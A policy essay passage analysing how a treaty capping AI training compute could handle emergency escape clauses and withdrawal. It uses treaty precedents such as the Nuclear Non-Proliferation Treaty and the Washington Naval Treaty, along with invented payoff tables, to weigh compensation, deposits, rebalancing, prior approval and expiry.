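Governments have not come close to negotiating a cap. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing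 models before release.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent also wanted American companies to keep their lead. The incident channel could one day carry notices of emergency training runs, but there is no reported limit on training that such a notice could suspend.

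In 2024, the Council of Europe adopted a binding framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which does not cap training. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although it should still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. A party can rely on these exclusions without giving notice or reasons.

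That may be tolerable in a convention about human rights, since other treaties still protect those rights. But it would defeat a cap on training, because almost any government could describe a very large model as a security project. A state could then escape the cap without compensating others, as the United States claimed it could do with its metal tariffs. Scher and colleagues cover military data centres in their draft but allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, which could tempt a state to call more of its sites sensitive.

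### North Korea's notice

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual model for a withdrawal clause that requires a state to give reasons. A state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice (Finke lists six months) and describe those events, but the treaty does not require anyone to accept the description.

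North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It complained of hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Finke notes that many states still do not recognise the withdrawal. But North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and UN sanctions did not end its programme.

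An AI treaty could easily prevent a state from reviving a suspended withdrawal notice by providing that the notice lapses when suspended. Otherwise a state could serve 364 days of a 12-month notice, suspend it, and remain one day from exit indefinitely. A harder problem is that having to give reasons did not restrain North Korea once it was willing to bear the sanctions. Notice gave other governments time to object but no way to make the departure safe for themselves, which is why Scher and colleagues added the duty to give up chips.

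Leaving out a suspension clause does not stop a state from suspending its participation in a treaty. In 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, although the treaty provided only for withdrawal. Russia accused the United States of failing to comply.

### A hypothetical run above the cap

Suppose that thirty states cap training at 10²⁴ operations. One of them, state A, announces that criminals are using a stolen model to attack hospitals and power grids, and that it must train a defensive model with ten times the permitted computation. The attacks may be as bad as state A claims, or it may want a lead over its rival, state B. None of the drafts works through such a case, so this section analyzes how the devices from trade and human rights law would perform, using invented payoffs.

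Exceeding the computation cap could bring a large advantage. According to figures that Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, using ten times the cap would bring the same gain as about two years of algorithmic progress.

The training run could also be quick. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would finish it in about 23 days, and 100,000 would finish it in just over two days. The draft's dispute procedure gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. That is very fast by the standards of the WTO or the European Court of Human Rights, but the larger cluster could finish training the model before the explanation was due.

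| Device | If the gain is enormous | If the harm is irreversible | If training is fast | If the evidence is secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Fails once the gain exceeds what the state can pay | Cannot repair the loss | Works if the state pays first | Needs no proof of the emergency |
| Rebalancing in kind | Removes the lead, but only when others catch up | Adds more dangerous runs | Begins too late | Needs no proof of the emergency |
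| Evidence judged after the run | Needs a very large penalty | Comes too late | Comes too late | Needs a reviewer both sides trust |
| Prior approval | Works if the chips cannot run without it | Can stop the run | Sets the pace itself | Needs a reviewer both sides trust |
| Automatic expiry | Leaves the lead in place | Leaves the model in place | Limits late runs only | Needs no proof until renewal |
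| Limits on reuse | Fail if one run is enough | Do nothing about the first run | Do nothing about the first run | Need no proof of the emergency |

### Compensation and deposits

State A could compensate other countries with computing capacity, for example by running approved medical or scientific models for them. Giving those countries the chips would be riskier, since they could use the chips to train models. State A could also offer tariff cuts, medicines or energy. If the defensive model found flaws in widely used software, State A could compensate the countries that bore the risk by sharing the repairs, though sharing the model itself would spread the danger.

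A promise to pay later is weak, because a state that gained a decisive lead might no longer care about its standing in the agreement. A deposit partly solves this problem. In the earlier example, a false claim was worth 15 and a reviewer rejected it half the time. Review failed to deter the claim because the party could lose only its future in the agreement, which was worth 20. If the party has already deposited 15 and forfeits the deposit on leaving, it can lose 35. The false claim is then worth 15 − 0.5 × 35 = −2.5. An honest claim, worth 10 and rejected one time in ten, is still worth 10 − 0.1 × 35 = 6.5.

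The more a government expects to gain from a lead in AI, the larger the deposit has to be. If the lead were worth 100, the total at stake would have to exceed 200, and the deposit would have to exceed 180. No sum a government could raise would deter it if it thought superintelligence would decide the balance of power for a century.

AI chips may be better collateral than money for an emergency clause. Scher and colleagues mention two ways to discourage withdrawal that could also secure such a clause. States could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate it, or the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. A state that lost most of its chips could not run its new model on a large scale, so the loss would reduce its gain from the model as well as add to its penalty. But the switches could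 also be used as weapons, and few governments would want a rival to be able to shut down their data centres during a crisis.

A deposit does not solve the problem of irreversible harm. The theory of efficient breach assumes that the escaping party can fully compensate the others. If a training run produces a system that its developers cannot control, there may be no one left to compensate, and a tribunal has no sensible way to price a small chance of that in advance.

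### Why rebalancing in kind could start a race

Rebalancing in kind would let state B and the others exceed the cap by the same amount. Suppose that a lead raises the leading state's payoff by 15 and lowers the other's by 15, and that each run above the cap lowers both states' payoffs by 3 because of the added risk.

| | State A's result | State B's result |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 0 | 0 |
| Only state A exceeds the cap | 12 | −18 |
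| Both exceed the cap | −6 | −6 |

If state B could match the run immediately, state A would expect to lose 6 and would have no reason to lie about an emergency. This argument for rebalancing in kind resembles the logic of nuclear deterrence, but it depends on state B responding quickly. State B might need months to build enough data centres, and state A would keep its lead in the meantime, perhaps long enough to make it permanent.

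The escape clause also depends on trust. If state B suspects that state A is about to invoke the clause or is training in secret, it can limit its loss to 6 by starting its own training run, but it could lose 18 by waiting. State A can reason the same way. Each run then gives the other state a new emergency to cite, and neither can be sure that the other has stopped at ten times the cap. OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals has a similar weakness.

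The problem is greatest when the first state to invoke the escape clause does so honestly. State A might need one large model to stop the attacks, but rebalancing would entitle 29 other states to train one too. If each training run carried an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, five runs would carry a combined chance of nearly 5 percent. A retaliatory training run also endangers countries that had nothing to do with the dispute, whereas a retaliatory tariff harms the economy of the country that set off the dispute and some consumers in the retaliating country.

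Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships, one party's withdrawal ended the limits for all parties. Japan gave notice in 1934, the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and the major naval powers began building much larger fleets. Japan's ambitions would probably have caused an arms race anyway, so the withdrawal clause was not solely to blame.

Drafters would have to explicitly rule out letting other states exceed a cap on AI training because one state has done so. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, each party may suspend its own obligations if another's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, and breach of a training cap seems a clear example. The agreement could instead authorise responses in other fields, such as tariffs or a halt to exports of chips and chip-making equipment. These would hurt the breaching state without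 adding to the number of dangerous models, though they might be too mild if the lead it gained were worth enough.

### Evidence and approval before the run

Review after the fact cannot undo a training run, so State A would have to prove its case before exceeding the limit by a large amount. It would apply to the technical body and wait for a decision. The wait need not defeat the purpose of an emergency clause. A ten-day review would be short compared with a run that takes 23 days on 10,000 chips, and the state would also need time to prepare data and test the model. If an attack is too urgent for a ten-day review, there will usually be too little time to train a new model anyway. This argument is weaker for a state that has 100,000 chips or could quickly adapt an existing model.

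The reviewers would have to decide whether the attacks are happening and whether state A really needs a model above the cap to defend against them. Evidence of the attacks may depend on intercepted messages or informants that state A cannot reveal. The need for the model is mostly a technical matter, and the reviewers could test whether existing models, or several smaller ones, would be enough. Since the defence need not stay secret even if the sources do, the reviewers could give state A the benefit of the doubt about the attacks but be strict about whether it needs the model. The European Court of Human Rights has likewise deferred more to governments on whether an emergency exists than on what they do about it.

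Scher and colleagues' draft would make it harder to share secret evidence, because the technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. This reassures both powers that nobody is hiding violations from them, but it also means that China would receive an American file on Chinese hackers. An emergency procedure would need a small panel, perhaps of security-cleared experts from countries that both sides accept, which would be required to keep the evidence to itself.

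It would also need a better voting rule. If a rival can refuse permission, it may reject an honest claim or demand something in exchange. This hold-up problem led trade negotiators to prefer compensation. A panel that decides by majority within a fixed period would avoid it. If the panel misses the deadline, the request should be treated as refused, whereas the EU's AI Act treats silence as consent.

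Approval matters only if state A cannot start the run without it. Scher and colleagues suggest hardware locks that stop new chips from working without permission from several parties. They also warn that current technology probably has flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, so for now inspectors would have to be on site.

### Expiry and limits on reuse

When a trade safeguard ends, imports can enter freely again, but state A would still have the model it had trained under the escape clause, even if its permission expired automatically. The clause would therefore have to limit use of the model as well as training, and require state A to delete it when the emergency ended. Inspectors could watch state A delete one copy but could hardly prove that no other existed, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable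 drive. State A's engineers would also remember what they had learned.

Keeping the model inside a monitored data centre from the start would help more than a promise to delete it later. An international project of the kind Forethought proposes could go further and do the training. State A would then get its defence without gaining an exclusive lead. The project would need a large, secure facility before any emergency, and Finke doubts that states would readily create such a powerful institution.

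An expiry date can keep approval for one run from becoming a standing licence. The 30-day limit in Scher and colleagues' draft would not do this reliably, because 10,000 chips could complete a run at ten times the cap in that time. A permission should specify the amount of computation as well as the dates.

Limits on reusing an escape clause work badly when the first use may be decisive. A state that has gained a two-year lead may not mind waiting seven years for another chance. A limit on how far a state may exceed the cap each time would be more useful. At the historical rate of progress, going to twice the cap would give a state a lead of seven or eight months instead of two years, which reduces both the temptation and the probable harm. Limits on reuse could then stop a state from exceeding the cap repeatedly by small amounts.

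### A paid escape, a verified escape or none

A paid escape is easiest to justify when a state wants to exceed the cap modestly, say by training at up to twice the limit, and the model's risks are well understood. The state doesn't need a rival's permission or have to reveal secrets. Paying keeps it in good standing, so inspectors stay in its data centres, whereas a state that broke the agreement would throw them out. The payment could fund defences against the harms the training run might cause. This works only while the gain from exceeding the cap stays below the price and money can repair the harm.

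For larger excesses over the limit, verification has the advantage that reviewers can consider why a state wants to exceed it. A state that wants a lead may be willing to pay more than one that needs to protect its hospitals, so a high price could favor the wrong applicant. Reviewers can reject the first state and approve the second before either trains a model. Because reviewers will make mistakes, and an approved model may still be dangerous, even a well-justified training run needs strict safeguards throughout.

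Opponents of any escape can reply that both systems rely too much on judgement under pressure. Even a good reviewer may make a mistake, and one mistaken approval could be catastrophic if a single run might cause human extinction. Without an exception, inspectors need to establish only how much computation a run uses, not why. Scher and colleagues come close to this position. Under their draft, unauthorised development beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the state's explanation. Existing models remain available, and the two leading powers can raise the cap if both see a need.

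The drawback of that clarity is that the Council could turn down an honest state that is facing a serious attack. A run to stop the attack would then expose the state to Protective Actions, possibly including air strikes. Rosendorff and Milner's model predicts that a party under enough pressure will then abandon the agreement. For runs far above the cap, prior verification with a deposit seems the better choice if reviewers and hardware controls are good enough to enforce it. Until they are, the case for allowing no escape is stronger, because an emergency clause that nobody can police would mostly help states that want a lead.

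Whichever rule the parties choose, they would have to make withdrawing from the treaty at least as hard as using its escape clause. Under Finke's terms, a state could leave after four months without paying a deposit or convincing a reviewer. If an emergency run required both, a state that only wanted a lead would give notice of withdrawal instead and build its data centre during the four months.
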